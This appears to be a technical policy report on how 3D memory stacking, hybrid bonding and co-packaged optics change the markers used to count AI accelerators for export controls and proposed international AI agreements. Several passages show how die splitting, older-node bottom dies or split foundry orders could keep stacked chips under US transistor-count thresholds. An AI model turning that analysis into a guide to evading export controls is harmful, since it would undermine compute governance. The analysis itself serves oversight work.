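Heat is the biggest obstacle to putting a lot of memory on top of a powerful processor. The processor's heat has to pass through the memory to reach the cooler, and DRAM works poorly at high temperatures. In December 2025, the Belgian research centre imec presented simulations of four 12-layer HBM stacks on top of a GPU, the type of processor in NVIDIA's accelerators. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the simulated GPU reached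 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the HBM was beside it and the cooling was the same.

The researchers then reduced the peak temperature to 70.8°C by merging HBM stacks, improving the silicon that carries heat away, cooling the package from both sides and halving the processor's clock frequency. Halving the frequency lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, which imec treats as a key target for the memory, but made AI training steps 28% slower. imec says the package would still outperform the side-by-side design because it can fit more processors into the same area.

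imec also tried removing the HBM base die, which would eliminate a marker. If a manufacturer did this and moved the base die's functions into the processor, a foundry could no longer count base-die wafers to estimate the supply of memory.

A later imec study turns the memory dies on their edges, like books on a shelf, with strips of heat-conducting material between them. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, compared this arrangement with flat memory covering the whole processor:

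| Simulated arrangement | Memory | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Flat dies covering the processor | 202 GB | 121.7°C |
| Upright dies 3 mm high, silicon strips | 202 GB | 103.4°C |
| Upright dies 5 mm high, copper strips | 337 GB | 100.2°C |
| Same, with twice as many thinner dies | 674 GB | 118.7°C |
| Upright dies 5 mm high, diamond strips | 337 GB | 86.9°C |

If the memory has to stay below 100°C, only the diamond version in this table is cool enough. It assumes very large DRAM dies, and its peak rises to 91.5°C with smaller dies, which are easier to make. Chen and colleagues prefer the 3-millimetre version because more memory and bandwidth barely shortened the simulated training time. At 103.4°C, that version would need more cooling or a slower processor to stay below the limit.

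In both studies, solder bumps attach the memory to the processor. Hybrid bonding would probably help with the heat. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks*, measured a real pair of bonded dies and found that the bonded layer conducted more than 9 watts per metre per degree. Chen and colleagues assume 3.6 for their 13-micrometre layer of solder bumps. If the bonded layer is about 3 micrometres thick, it resists heat roughly a tenth as much. The thin wiring layers in the same bonded sample conducted only 1 to 3 watts per metre per degree, so better bonds would not solve the whole problem.

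Designs that stack a full set of HBM on top of a fast processor still exist mostly in simulation. A slower processor under one or two layers of DRAM is much easier to cool, which makes this approach attractive to companies that can't buy the best logic.

### Chinese designs with older logic

Hybrid bonding can partly compensate for Chinese chipmakers' difficulties with advanced logic and HBM. In many AI tasks, the processor waits for data, so thousands of short connections to ordinary DRAM can make an older processor much more useful.

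The approach works on a small scale. In 2022, Alibaba's research arm presented measurements from a chip that bonded 55-nanometre logic to 25-nanometre DRAM. The chip was designed to recommend products to shoppers and handled 184 queries per second for each watt. Its performance on this narrow task does not show that the same technology could train a large AI model. Guo and colleagues at Peking University provide more recent evidence that Chinese researchers have access to fine-pitch bonding. The pads in their sample were about 2 micrometres apart, but the team tested how the sample conducted heat, not how fast it computed.

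In late 2025, Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made the much bolder claim that 14-nanometre logic bonded to 18-nanometre DRAM could rival NVIDIA's 4-nanometre processors. Press reports put the proposed chip's performance at 120 trillion operations per second and its efficiency at 2 trillion per watt. The H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with a power limit of 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion per watt. If Wei's figures also refer to 16-bit numbers, the proposed chip would be more efficient than an H100, but it would take about eight of them to match the speed of one H100. Wei's figures describe a proposal, so they are weaker evidence than Alibaba's measurements.

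Chips like Alibaba's are hard to recognise with the markers used so far because they have no separate HBM stack and no advanced logic. Their DRAM may also fall outside the US definition of advanced-node memory. Alibaba reported a density of 64 megabits per square millimetre, about a third of the 200-megabit limit. Counting TSVs might not help either, since a single memory layer bonded face to face with the logic may not need wires through the memory die.

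The best signs of such chips would be bonding lines and shipments of DRAM wafers to companies that make logic chips. Neither is proof on its own. For example, YMTC, China's largest flash-memory maker, already bonds memory wafers to logic wafers in large numbers for ordinary data storage.

### Counting the transistors in a stack

The US rule based on the estimated transistor count of the whole package matters more for stacked chips, because a designer can split a large processor into dies that each look unremarkable.

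Suppose that four 5-nanometre compute dies sit on a 12-nanometre die that handles communication. With the same assumed densities as in earlier examples, the count is:

| Die | Number | Area of each | Transistors per mm² | Count for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 5 nm | 4 | 50 mm² | 140 million | 7.0 billion | 28.0 billion |
| Communication, 12 nm | 1 | 220 mm² | 35 million | 7.7 billion | 7.7 billion |
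| Whole stack | 5 | – | – | – | 35.7 billion |

Each die has fewer than 8 billion transistors, and the compute dies together stay below the 30-billion limit, but the whole stack exceeds it. The stack would also exceed the 35-billion limit that applies to packages without HBM from January 2027. Its footprint would be only about 220 square millimetres, roughly a quarter of the area of the H100's compute die.

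If the designer used a 28-nanometre process with flat transistors for the bottom die, that die would not count and the total would drop to 28 billion. The chip would lose some speed and power efficiency, but its most powerful circuits would be the same. A stack made entirely from such older logic, like Alibaba's, would have a count of zero and never trigger the presumption, although the ordinary performance limits would still apply.

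The MI300X is a useful check on the formula. Assume that its compute dies measure 115 square millimetres and its lower dies 370, and that a 6-nanometre process fits 110 million transistors on a square millimetre. Each compute die then counts as 16.1 billion, just over half the limit. Each lower die counts as 40.7 billion and exceeds the limit by itself, although it does none of the main arithmetic. The total is:

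*8 × 16.1 + 4 × 40.7 = about 292 billion*

AMD (2024) puts the actual count at 153 billion, so the formula overstates it by about 90%. That is far more than for the H100, probably because the lower dies contain many communication circuits that take up a lot of space. The designer of a mid-sized stack would therefore have even more reason than the designer of a single die to ask for a count based on the layout files.

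Counting the transistors in a stack also requires one company to know about every die. TSMC can do this for an MI300X because it makes and bonds the parts. If one foundry made the compute dies in the first example and another made the communication die, each could truthfully report a small chip. Only the company that stacked the dies would know that the total was above 30 billion.

DRAM bonded to the processor might also count as HBM under the US definition, so a designer who replaces HBM with it cannot safely assume that the package qualifies for the higher transistor limit that applies to packages without HBM.

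### What stacking hides

Die size becomes a weaker marker. An MI300X compute die, at about 115 square millimetres, is not much larger than a phone processor, and a foundry making it for an unknown customer would have less reason for suspicion than if the die were 814 square millimetres. The lower dies are larger, but their circuits look more like those of a networking chip.

Memory may also disappear as a separate product. For the LP40, SK hynix would ship DRAM for bonding, and its sales records might not look like HBM records. Groq's current chip, the LP30, would already escape checks that look for HBM or advanced packaging. According to Patel and colleagues, it uses neither, because it stores its data in 500 megabytes of memory on the processor itself. Its die is close to the maximum size a lithography machine can print, so it can still be recognised by its die size. The LP40 would add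 large amounts of memory without a visible stack beside the processor.

Some new memory stacks will stay beside the processor but use DRAM other than HBM. Qualcomm plans to place stacks of LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, next to its AI250 accelerator. LaPedus writes in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* that samples should be available in mid-2027. An inspector looking at the package might recognise the arrangement, but someone counting only HBM would miss it.

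### Bonding lines, machines and wafers

Stacking also creates new signs of accelerator production at the companies that do the bonding. 凤凰网 reports that TSMC originally planned capacity for 20,000 SoIC wafers a month by the end of 2026, and now plans for 50,000 by the end of 2027. It is expanding at its AP7 site in Chiayi and AP8 in southern Taiwan. If the reported plans are correct, a few buildings will handle a large share of the world's stacked processors.

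TSMC could count the bonded dies exactly, but an outsider who knew only the number of wafers could not. About 63 bottom dies the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, so 10,000 wafers could hold about 630,000 before losses, enough for 630,000 accelerators with one bottom die each or 315,000 with two. NVIDIA has not published the number of bottom dies per accelerator for Feynman. Some SoIC wafers also become other products, such as AMD's desktop and server CPUs with extra memory stacked on or under the processor.

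The bonding machines are easier for outsiders to trace because few companies make them and each sale is large. Tom's Hardware relays a report that SK hynix ordered its first hybrid-bonding system for mass production in March 2026. The system combined machines from Besi and the American company Applied Materials and cost about 20 billion won, or $15 million. An order like this can reveal a company's plans a year or more before its products appear.

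The number of machines is a less reliable guide to the number of accelerators. If one machine places 1,000 dies an hour and runs for 7,000 hours a year, it could place 7 million dies, enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight compute dies each. A company would need very few machines to build many accelerators, so even one unexplained sale could matter. The buyer might have another use for the machine, though. Makers of camera sensors and flash memory use machines that bond whole wafers, and CPU makers also use machines that place single dies. Single-die machines are probably the better marker for accelerators like the MI300X, but a Chinese design with matching logic and DRAM wafers could use the more common whole-wafer machines.

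Wafers prepared for hybrid bonding also look distinctive. Chen and Gupta write that designers add many unused copper pads to help the surface polish evenly, and that pads typically cover 40% to 90% of the surface. Even before bonding, an inspector with a microscope would see a dense, regular field of copper and could tell that the wafer was meant for stacking. The inspector would need the layout or the order to know whether it was for an accelerator.

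The purpose of a DRAM wafer with such a surface would be much easier to guess if it arrived at a logic foundry. Memory makers normally package their own DRAM, so regular deliveries of unpackaged wafers would suggest that the foundry was bonding memory to processors. Monitoring these deliveries might become the best replacement for counting HBM stacks, if the inspector had access to them.

### Inspecting a finished stack

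Once the dies are bonded, inspectors have three main ways of looking inside without cutting the package open: X-rays, infrared light and sound.

X-rays show copper clearly against silicon and can still reveal HBM beside the processor, the interposer's wiring and often the larger TSVs. Individual bonding pads are much harder to see because pads at a 2-micrometre pitch are only about 1 micrometre wide, compared with 20 micrometres for the solder bumps in the X-ray experiment on HBM-like stacks. Good laboratory X-ray microscopes can resolve details of about a micrometre in a small sample, but they usually do worse with a whole package because its size keeps the microscope from getting close. An inspector could probably establish that a processor had several layers, but might not be able to trace the connections between them.

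Infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres passes through silicon. With a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres and a strong lens (a numerical aperture of 0.85), the smallest separation an ordinary microscope can resolve is about:

*0.61 × 1.3 ÷ 0.85 = 0.93 micrometres*

Infrared imaging can barely resolve pads 2 micrometres apart. Metal also blocks infrared light, and in a face-to-face stack the pads lie between the wiring layers of both dies. Infrared works best before metal blocks the view, or for checking alignment marks and gaps in areas without much wiring. An inspector would also have to remove the package's lid to use it.

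Acoustic microscopes send high-frequency sound into the package and record the echoes. Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres per second, so at 200 megahertz its wavelength is 42 micrometres, far too long to show the pads. But even a very thin air gap reflects sound strongly, and a dust particle can create a gap hundreds of micrometres wide. Manufacturers therefore use acoustic inspection to find failed bonds, but perfect bonds are harder to detect because they return little echo.

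A laboratory generally has to destroy the stack to learn what its layers do. Guo and colleagues prepared more than ten samples to study a stack of only two dies. They removed layers one at a time, used an ion beam to expose the fine wiring, and polished one sample at a shallow angle to spread the bonded layer over a wider surface. Commercial laboratories can do similar work on an accelerator, as TechInsights did with the MI300X, but it takes far too long to do on every package in a shipment. An inspector at a port could X-ray a sample of packages and compare them with one a laboratory had already taken apart. That would work well for a known product such as the MI300X, but much less well for an unfamiliar design.

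## Optical engines enter the package, from 2025

Co-packaged optics (CPO) add an optical engine to the package to convert electrical signals to light and back. NVIDIA and Broadcom already have network switches with optical engines next to the switch chip, but most plans to put engines next to an accelerator's compute die are for 2028 or later. An engine next to a switch chip shows only that someone is building a fast network, so the engine's position matters for recognising accelerators.

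### From the chip to the fibre

Copper cables can carry 200 gigabits per second per lane for about two metres at most, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). Data centres use light for longer distances. So far they have mostly converted the signals in pluggable modules, small metal units that technicians push into the front panel of a switch or server. The chip's electrical signals cross 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board to the module and arrive weak and distorted, so a signal processor in the module restores them before the module turns them into light.

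An optical engine sits so close to the chip that it doesn't need that signal processor, which cuts the power needed for the conversion by roughly two-thirds. The engine usually consists of two dies. The electrical die amplifies the chip's signals to drive the photonic die, which guides light through narrow channels.

NVIDIA keeps the laser that supplies the light outside the package. NVIDIA's *A New Era in Data Center Networking* describes laser modules that plug into the switch's front panel, where a technician can replace a faulty one without opening the switch. A fibre carries the laser's steady light to the photonic die, and a modulator varies the light's brightness to represent the data.

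NVIDIA uses micro-ring modulators, tiny rings beside the light channels. Each ring draws light of one wavelength out of the channel. A small voltage shifts that wavelength, which controls how much light gets past. The modulator uses four brightness levels, each standing for two bits, so it sets the level 100 billion times per second to send 200 gigabits per second.

A fibre attachment unit then holds a row of fibres against the photonic die. The manufacturer must align the fibres to within about a micrometre, or too much light escapes. At the other end of the link, a photodiode turns the light back into a current, which an electrical die amplifies.

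An engine that handles 1.6 terabits per second in each direction needs eight 200-gigabit lanes each way. With one wavelength per fibre, that takes 16 fibres, plus those that bring in the laser light.

### TSMC's COUPE platform

TSMC's optical engine, COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine), stacks an electrical die on top of a photonic die. TSMC joins the two by hybrid bonding, on the same kind of SoIC line that bonds processors, so some of its planned SoIC capacity will go into network equipment.

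Tom's Hardware's *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) foundry roadmaps* sets out three stages, each of which moves the engine closer to the processor:

| Stage | Position of the engine | Bandwidth | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUPE on PCB | In a pluggable module | 1.6 Tb/s | TSMC planned qualification for 2025 and mass production for 2026 |
| COUPE on substrate | Beside a switch chip | 6.4 Tb/s | TSMC planned mass production for the second half of 2026 |
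| COUPE on interposer | In the processor package | 12.8 Tb/s | Exploratory, with no date |

The date for the second stage comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Targets 2H26 COUPE on Substrate* (2026), which cites the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. In *TSMC pushes silicon photonics platform to mass production* (2026), van Gerven expects full adoption to take many years.

NVIDIA's first optical switches match the second stage in position, with COUPE-based engines beside the switch chip, but each engine runs at the first stage's speed of 1.6 terabits per second.

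Only the third stage would make the engine a marker of accelerators. That stage may be further off partly because space is limited. TSMC expects COUPE to carry 0.5 terabits per second per millimetre in 2026 and 4 terabits by 2030. Patel and colleagues put the bandwidth of each Rubin processor's links to its neighbours at 14.4 terabits per second. If TSMC's figures are per millimetre of the chip's edge, those links would take up 28.8 millimetres at the 2026 density, more than the short side of the largest die a lithography machine can print, and HBM needs room along the same edges. At the 2030 density, the links would take up only 3.6 millimetres.

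TSMC has not settled on one approach for the next generation. Han (2026) reports in *TSMC tackles the AI I/O wall with two COUPE bandwidth paths* that the company presented two options in August.

Among other foundries, Samsung plans to put optical engines beside switch chips by 2028 and on a processor's interposer in 2029 or 2030. Intel designed its optical chiplet for processors from the start and has announced no plans to use it in switches. An Intel engine would therefore be a better sign of a processor than a COUPE engine would be, although the processor could be an ordinary CPU. Intel demonstrated a prototype in 2024, but nobody has adopted the chiplet commercially.

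GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that does not make the most advanced logic, wants to sell optical engines for other companies' chips. If an engine needs a more advanced electrical die than GlobalFoundries can make, another foundry could supply it. Under BIS's transistor-count rule, the transistors on an electrical die made at 16/14 nanometres or below would probably count towards the package's total.

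### Optical switches

AI data centres have two kinds of network. The scale-out network connects servers throughout the building, while the scale-up network connects a smaller group of accelerators so closely that they can share memory. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, each accelerator has 7,200 gigabits per second of scale-up bandwidth and 800 of scale-out bandwidth.

CPO started in the scale-out network. In March 2025 NVIDIA announced two optical switches, Quantum-X, due later that year, and Spectrum-X, due in 2026, according to Optics & Photonics News. Broadcom's equivalent is Bailly, a switch with a total bandwidth of 51.2 terabits per second, which Meta evaluated in a study it presented in 2025. In all three products, the optics sit beside the switch chip.

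In January 2026, Patel and colleagues expected few customers to buy the first generation. They calculated that CPO would lower the total cost of a large cluster by only 3%, or by up to 7% if the customer could also remove a layer of switches. Customers worried about repairs and about losing the bargaining power they have when several companies compete to sell them modules.

Adoption was slow. In November 2026, the cloud company Lambda announced what it called the world's first large-scale deployment, a network of NVIDIA optical switches connecting more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra accelerators in Quebec. Each switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second and 18 removable laser modules, according to Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*. The accelerators have no optical engines in their packages, so an inspector could not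 tell from examining one that it had come from an optical network.

### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

The scale-up network matters more for recognising accelerators because its links start at the accelerator. NVIDIA has kept these links on copper for as long as possible, but its larger systems need optics because copper cannot reach across many racks.

The first such system is the Rubin Ultra NVL576, which joins eight racks of 72 accelerators. Patel and colleagues report that copper will connect the accelerators to switches within each rack, and optics on the switches will connect the racks. They expect NVIDIA to build only a few for testing. NVIDIA has already built a prototype from older GB200 hardware, according to The Decoder.

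Rubin Ultra was due in 2027, but the NVL576 may be late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's view that NVIDIA will have no production-ready optical switch for scale-up networks before Feynman. NVIDIA replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but would not say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one.

NVIDIA has given different accounts of how much of its Feynman system will use optical links. The company plans to join eight of its denser Kyber racks, each with 144 accelerators, into a system called NVL1152. A technical post from the company describes direct optical links between racks, but chief executive Jensen Huang told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO". If every link were optical, each accelerator would need an optical engine in its own package, because an optical link has to convert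 the signal at both ends.

Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*, supports the second reading. Citing a report by the Japanese publication Nikkei xTech, he writes that Feynman processors will be the first to have CPO, in 2028. Patel and colleagues still expect copper inside the racks because optics has cost, reliability and manufacturing problems, though they say this could easily change. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, also describes NVIDIA's plan as a roadmap for switches.

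The evidence for optics beside the switch is somewhat stronger. NVIDIA's post is more specific than Huang's remark, and the optical products Mujtaba lists for Feynman (NVLink 8 CPO and Spectrum 7) appear to be networking parts. But the system is about two years away.

| Product | Expected or actual date | Position of the optics |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Bailly | Meta presented results in 2025 | Beside the switch chip |
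| NVIDIA Quantum-X and Spectrum-X | 2025 and 2026 | Beside the switch chip |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2027, possibly later | Beside the switch chip |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 2028 | Beside the switch chip, or also beside the compute die if "all CPO" is literal |
| AMD MI500 | Around 2028 (reported) | Beside the compute die (reported) |

Mujtaba also reports AMD's plan, which involves GlobalFoundries. Amazon may use optics for its Trainium4 accelerator too. Patel and colleagues expect Trainium4 to account for most of the $1 billion in annual revenue that the optics company Celestial AI hopes to reach by the end of 2028. Their forecast suggests large orders but does not show whether the engines will be beside the accelerator or the switch.

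Custom accelerators could get optics at about the same time. On 2 December 2026, MediaTek and the optical-engine company Ayar Labs announced that they had completed the designs of several COUPE-based engines and sent them for manufacture. Customers are still waiting for the first samples. Photonics Online's *Ayar Labs And MediaTek Collaborate To Tape Out Portfolio Of Optical Engines* says the engines are for both processors and switches. An order for them could therefore be for an accelerator or for networking equipment, and TSMC would need to know the customer's package design to tell which.

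### Engines beside the package

Some companies are choosing a compromise called near-packaged optics (NPO), which puts the engine on the circuit board close to the package, often in a socket. The electrical path is still short, but a technician can replace the engine. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) describes NPO as a hedge against the problems of CPO and cites analysts who expect sales to last until the end of the decade.

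Tu (2026), in *CPO nears mass production*, lists alignment, repairs and manufacturing yield among those problems. If an engine in a socket is faulty, only the engine is lost, but a faulty engine fixed inside a package may mean losing the processor and its HBM as well.

An accelerator with near-packaged optics would leave the packaging plant looking like one that uses copper. The circuit board assembler would be the first to see the optical engines and the accelerator together, but it can already identify the accelerator by its product number.

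NVIDIA itself may use NPO. In July 2026, TechNews' *輝達暫棄台積電 COUPE 方案* (2026) relayed a market rumour that the company had temporarily shelved COUPE and would use technology from Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry. The reported reasons were TSMC's difficulties with the couplers that pass light between the die and the fibres, and slow progress on its design tools. chippub, a newsletter, says the NVL576 will use near-packaged engines, which would fit the rumour, but neither is strong evidence. Lambda's announcement four months later shows that NVIDIA's existing optical switches are in use, but not what the company has chosen for the next generation.

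### What the new suppliers can count

Optical links bring in companies that previously had little to do with accelerator packages. NVIDIA says that TSMC makes its optical engines and that SPIL, a Taiwanese OSAT, assembles and tests the finished switch package. Lumentum, Coherent and Sumitomo assemble and test the lasers, while Corning, Browave, Senko and TFC are among the suppliers of fibres and connectors.

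| Company | What it can count | Main problem in estimating accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Electrical dies, photonic dies and finished engines | The same platform supplies pluggable modules, switches and processors |
| SPIL | Finished switch packages | The number of switches per accelerator depends on the network |
| Lumentum, Coherent, Sumitomo | Laser modules | One module supplies several engines |
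| Corning, Browave, Senko, TFC | Fibre attachments, fibres and connectors | Other data-centre and telecom customers buy similar parts |
| Tower | Photonic dies | The same dies can go into pluggable or near-packaged products |

Of these companies, the one that assembles the package is best placed to recognise an accelerator, because it can see whether the optical engine is going next to a switch chip or a compute die. But it would learn little from the engine itself. If TSMC put optical engines on an interposer with a compute die and HBM, for example, it would already know from the die and the memory that the package was an accelerator.

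The suppliers further away would gain more new information, but it would be less precise. A laser maker might see NVIDIA's orders double without knowing whether NVIDIA was building more accelerators, connecting the same number through more switches or replacing copper. NVIDIA has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent and signed multiyear purchase agreements. Those orders will reveal more about its long-term plans than about how many accelerators it ships in a given quarter.

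Companies that test optical engines could count them before anyone joins them to an expensive chip, because each engine has to be checked with light as well as electricity. Makers of the test and alignment machines would see only how much capacity their customers were building, and some of that capacity would serve pluggable modules.

Tower's growth shows how hard such signs are to interpret. *Tower Semiconductor to invest $4 billion in Japanese ops* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Tower plans to make 40 times as much at its Japanese optical hub in 2029 as in 2025. AI networks are probably the main reason for an expansion that large. But *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs* (Semiconductor Today) describes photonic dies that suit both pluggable modules and near-packaged sockets, so Tower may not be able to tell from the wafer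 which product a die will end up in.

### Estimating accelerators from optical engines

For engines beside switches, the number of accelerators depends on the layout of the network. Suppose that each accelerator has one 800-gigabit link to the scale-out network, and that every layer of switches has enough bandwidth for all the accelerators to communicate at full speed. In a two-layer network, each accelerator then needs three switch ports: one on the lower switch for its own link, another on the lower switch for the link upwards, and one on the upper switch to receive it. Every further layer adds two ports. This gives:

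*engines per accelerator = (2L − 1) × 0.8 ÷ b*

Here *L* is the number of layers and *b* is the bandwidth of an engine in terabits per second. Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to move from 1.6-terabit to 3.2-terabit engines in its Quantum switches. For 100,000 accelerators, the totals are:

| Network | Switch ports | Engines at 1.6 Tb/s | Engines at 3.2 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 300,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
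| Three layers | 500,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |

The largest total is more than three times the smallest. A network with pluggable modules would need no engines, so counting engines also gives no information about accelerators in such networks.

Lambda's network is a useful example. According to Patel and colleagues, a network with *L* layers of *k*-port switches can connect up to 2 × (*k* ÷ 2)^*L* accelerators. For two layers of 144-port switches, the limit is:

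*2 × 72² = 10,368*

This is close to the size of Lambda's cluster. A full network would have 216 switches. NVIDIA's first Quantum optical switch has 72 engines, so the network would have 15,552 engines and 3,888 laser modules. Someone who knew the design could calculate the number of accelerators from either number. But if Lambda doubled the cluster, it would need a third layer of switches, and there would be 2.5 engines per accelerator instead of 1.5.

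The number of engines in a "switch" depends on whether the word refers to one package or the complete box. NVIDIA describes a package with six optical subassemblies of three engines each, or 18 in total, and a bandwidth of 28.8 terabits per second. The complete 144-port switch has four times that bandwidth, 115.2 terabits per second. The figures agree if the box contains four such packages. A packaging company might therefore report four units where a data centre would report one.

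Switches for the scale-up network would be a better guide to the number of accelerators than those for the scale-out network, because NVIDIA makes its NVLink switches to connect accelerators, whereas Ethernet switches can also serve ordinary servers. Someone who knew how many optical NVLink switches went into each NVL576 could estimate the number of systems and multiply by 576. But this would miss every Rubin Ultra accelerator in the smaller, all-copper systems, which NVIDIA will probably sell in much larger numbers.

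If the engines move next to the compute die, the network layout no longer affects the count. The remaining uncertainty is how many engines each accelerator has. This depends on the bandwidth of the accelerator and of the engine:

| Scale-up bandwidth of the accelerator | 1.6 Tb/s engines | 6.4 Tb/s engines | 12.8 Tb/s engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Tb/s (as in Blackwell) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 14.4 Tb/s (as in Rubin) | 9 | 3 | 2 |

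These numbers hold only if optics carry all the scale-up traffic. A million 12.8-terabit engines could supply between 500,000 and a million accelerators. Counting HBM stacks gives a similarly imprecise estimate, but nearly all leading accelerators already use them.

An outsider could check for optics more easily than for most other markers. Fibres or optical connectors have to leave the package, so an inspector may be able to see them without an X-ray. The inspector could then look for HBM to tell an accelerator from a switch. This would usually work, although some networking chips use HBM too. An accelerator without fibres could still belong to a large optical network, as those in Quebec do.

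### When pluggable modules disappear

Data centre operators that use pluggable modules buy them as separate products, often from several suppliers. Patel and colleagues estimate that modules account for 60% of the networking cost in a three-layer Blackwell Ultra cluster, and networking for 15% of the cluster's total cost, so modules make up about 9% of the total.

The number of modules also roughly indicates the cluster's size. In a three-layer network, each accelerator needs five switch ports and one server port, and each of these six ports could need optics. Patel and colleagues' power estimate for a cluster of 200,000 accelerators implies about a million 800-gigabit modules, or five per accelerator. This roughly matches the port count, since some modules serve two ports and use less power per port than two separate modules. Someone who saw orders for a million fast modules would have good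 reason to suspect a very large AI cluster, even without knowing anything about the accelerators.

With CPO, the optical engines ship inside the switch. A 144-port switch that would have needed 72 separate two-port modules can cross a border as one item. Module suppliers then have no record of the sale, so anyone who relies on their figures will miss it. InnoLight, a Chinese company and one of the biggest module suppliers, has already adapted by developing a near-packaged product with Tower, and the product entered early production in California in November 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Innolight starts US NPO pilot production with Tower for AI optical interconnects* (2026).

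Companies that sell optical switches gain the information about customers' networks that module makers lose. NVIDIA in particular would know how many accelerators and optical ports a customer had bought. It could notice if a customer's network was much too large for its known accelerators, which might mean the customer had obtained others elsewhere. Governments and researchers would need NVIDIA's cooperation to make the same comparison.

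Data centres would still buy some optical parts separately. If servers keep pluggable modules at their end of each link, a cluster would need about one 800-gigabit module per accelerator, however many layers its network has. Purchases of removable laser modules could also partly replace purchases of pluggable modules as a sign of how many accelerators a cluster has. A 144-port switch has 18 laser modules, each supplying eight ports. A cluster therefore needs three laser modules for every eight accelerators in a two-layer network, or five for every eight in a three-layer one, and data centres will also buy spares. But NewPhotonics builds the laser into the photonic die, and Samsung plans to bring lasers into the processor package from about 2030, so neither design would need separate laser modules.

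TrendForce forecasts that CPO could reach 35% of optical modules in AI data centres by 2030, which would leave about two-thirds of the market to pluggable and near-packaged products. During the transition, a fall in a customer's module orders could mean that it is building fewer clusters or that it has switched to CPO, so anyone estimating accelerator numbers from module sales would also have to count optical switches.

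## Counting accelerators in the supply chain of 2026 to 2028

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI development. Most of these agreements would need a reliable count of the world's accelerators, and the counting would start in the factories. The proposals mostly describe the supply chain of 2023, with a few advanced logic factories, three makers of HBM and TSMC's CoWoS lines.

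### What the proposals would monitor

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of who owns each accelerator. Inspectors would use it to pick a random sample of chips and check whether their owners had broken agreed rules on training AI models. A group of governments would count the chips at the factories. Shavit considered this practical because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Shavit warned that the plants that then cut and package the wafers were less concentrated, so companies would have to record every transfer, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing wafers or dies.

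Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested a registry of production sites, backed by factory inspections and inventory audits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that inspectors could check whether a factory has made more than a permitted number of chips and whether it makes only authorised designs.

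*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that an international body track chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Chipmakers, factories and suppliers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory output logs, customs documents and purchases by large cloud companies.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Monitoring would cover the manufacture of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap annual production.

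*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that six include tracking chip production. It describes a system that follows every new accelerator from fabrication to installation in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this system to work with today's supply chain, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed.

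| Proposal | Production stages | Concentration it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chip factories, then every transfer through cutting and packaging to the owner | Fewer than two dozen factories at 14 nm or below |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Equipment and materials, chip factories, sales | Few suppliers of critical machines and components |
| Scher and colleagues | HBM, logic, testing, packaging, assembly | TSMC with about 90% of advanced logic; two or three HBM makers; ASML as the only maker of EUV machines |
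| Koopmanschap and Barten | Fabrication, testing, packaging, installation | TSMC in logic and CoWoS; three HBM makers; ASML |

### Where the lists are out of date

A list of TSMC and the three memory makers still includes every company that makes base dies for HBM4 in 2026, but it would be incomplete if Intel started making them for HBM4E.

Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. A list of those plants is already incomplete, because SK hynix's base dies use a 12-nanometre process and an inspector at the listed plants might never see them. Tracking ASML's EUV machines would not find these dies either, because factories can make 12-nanometre chips without EUV. Samsung makes its base dies in its foundry business, so inspectors who visited only its memory lines would miss them.

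Shavit's older and broader threshold of 14 nanometres works better here because it covers the foundry-made base dies of both SK hynix and Samsung. But its factory count needs updating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still uses the 2023 figure of fewer than two dozen factories to argue that a chip registry is practical.

Omitting bonding lines will matter more by 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield, and think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. But in the same month, Intel was reportedly close to a contract to package NVIDIA's Feynman. Feynman's dies may also pass through TSMC's SoIC lines before packaging. Groq's planned LP40, which uses bonded DRAM, could be missing from both the HBM and CoWoS counts.

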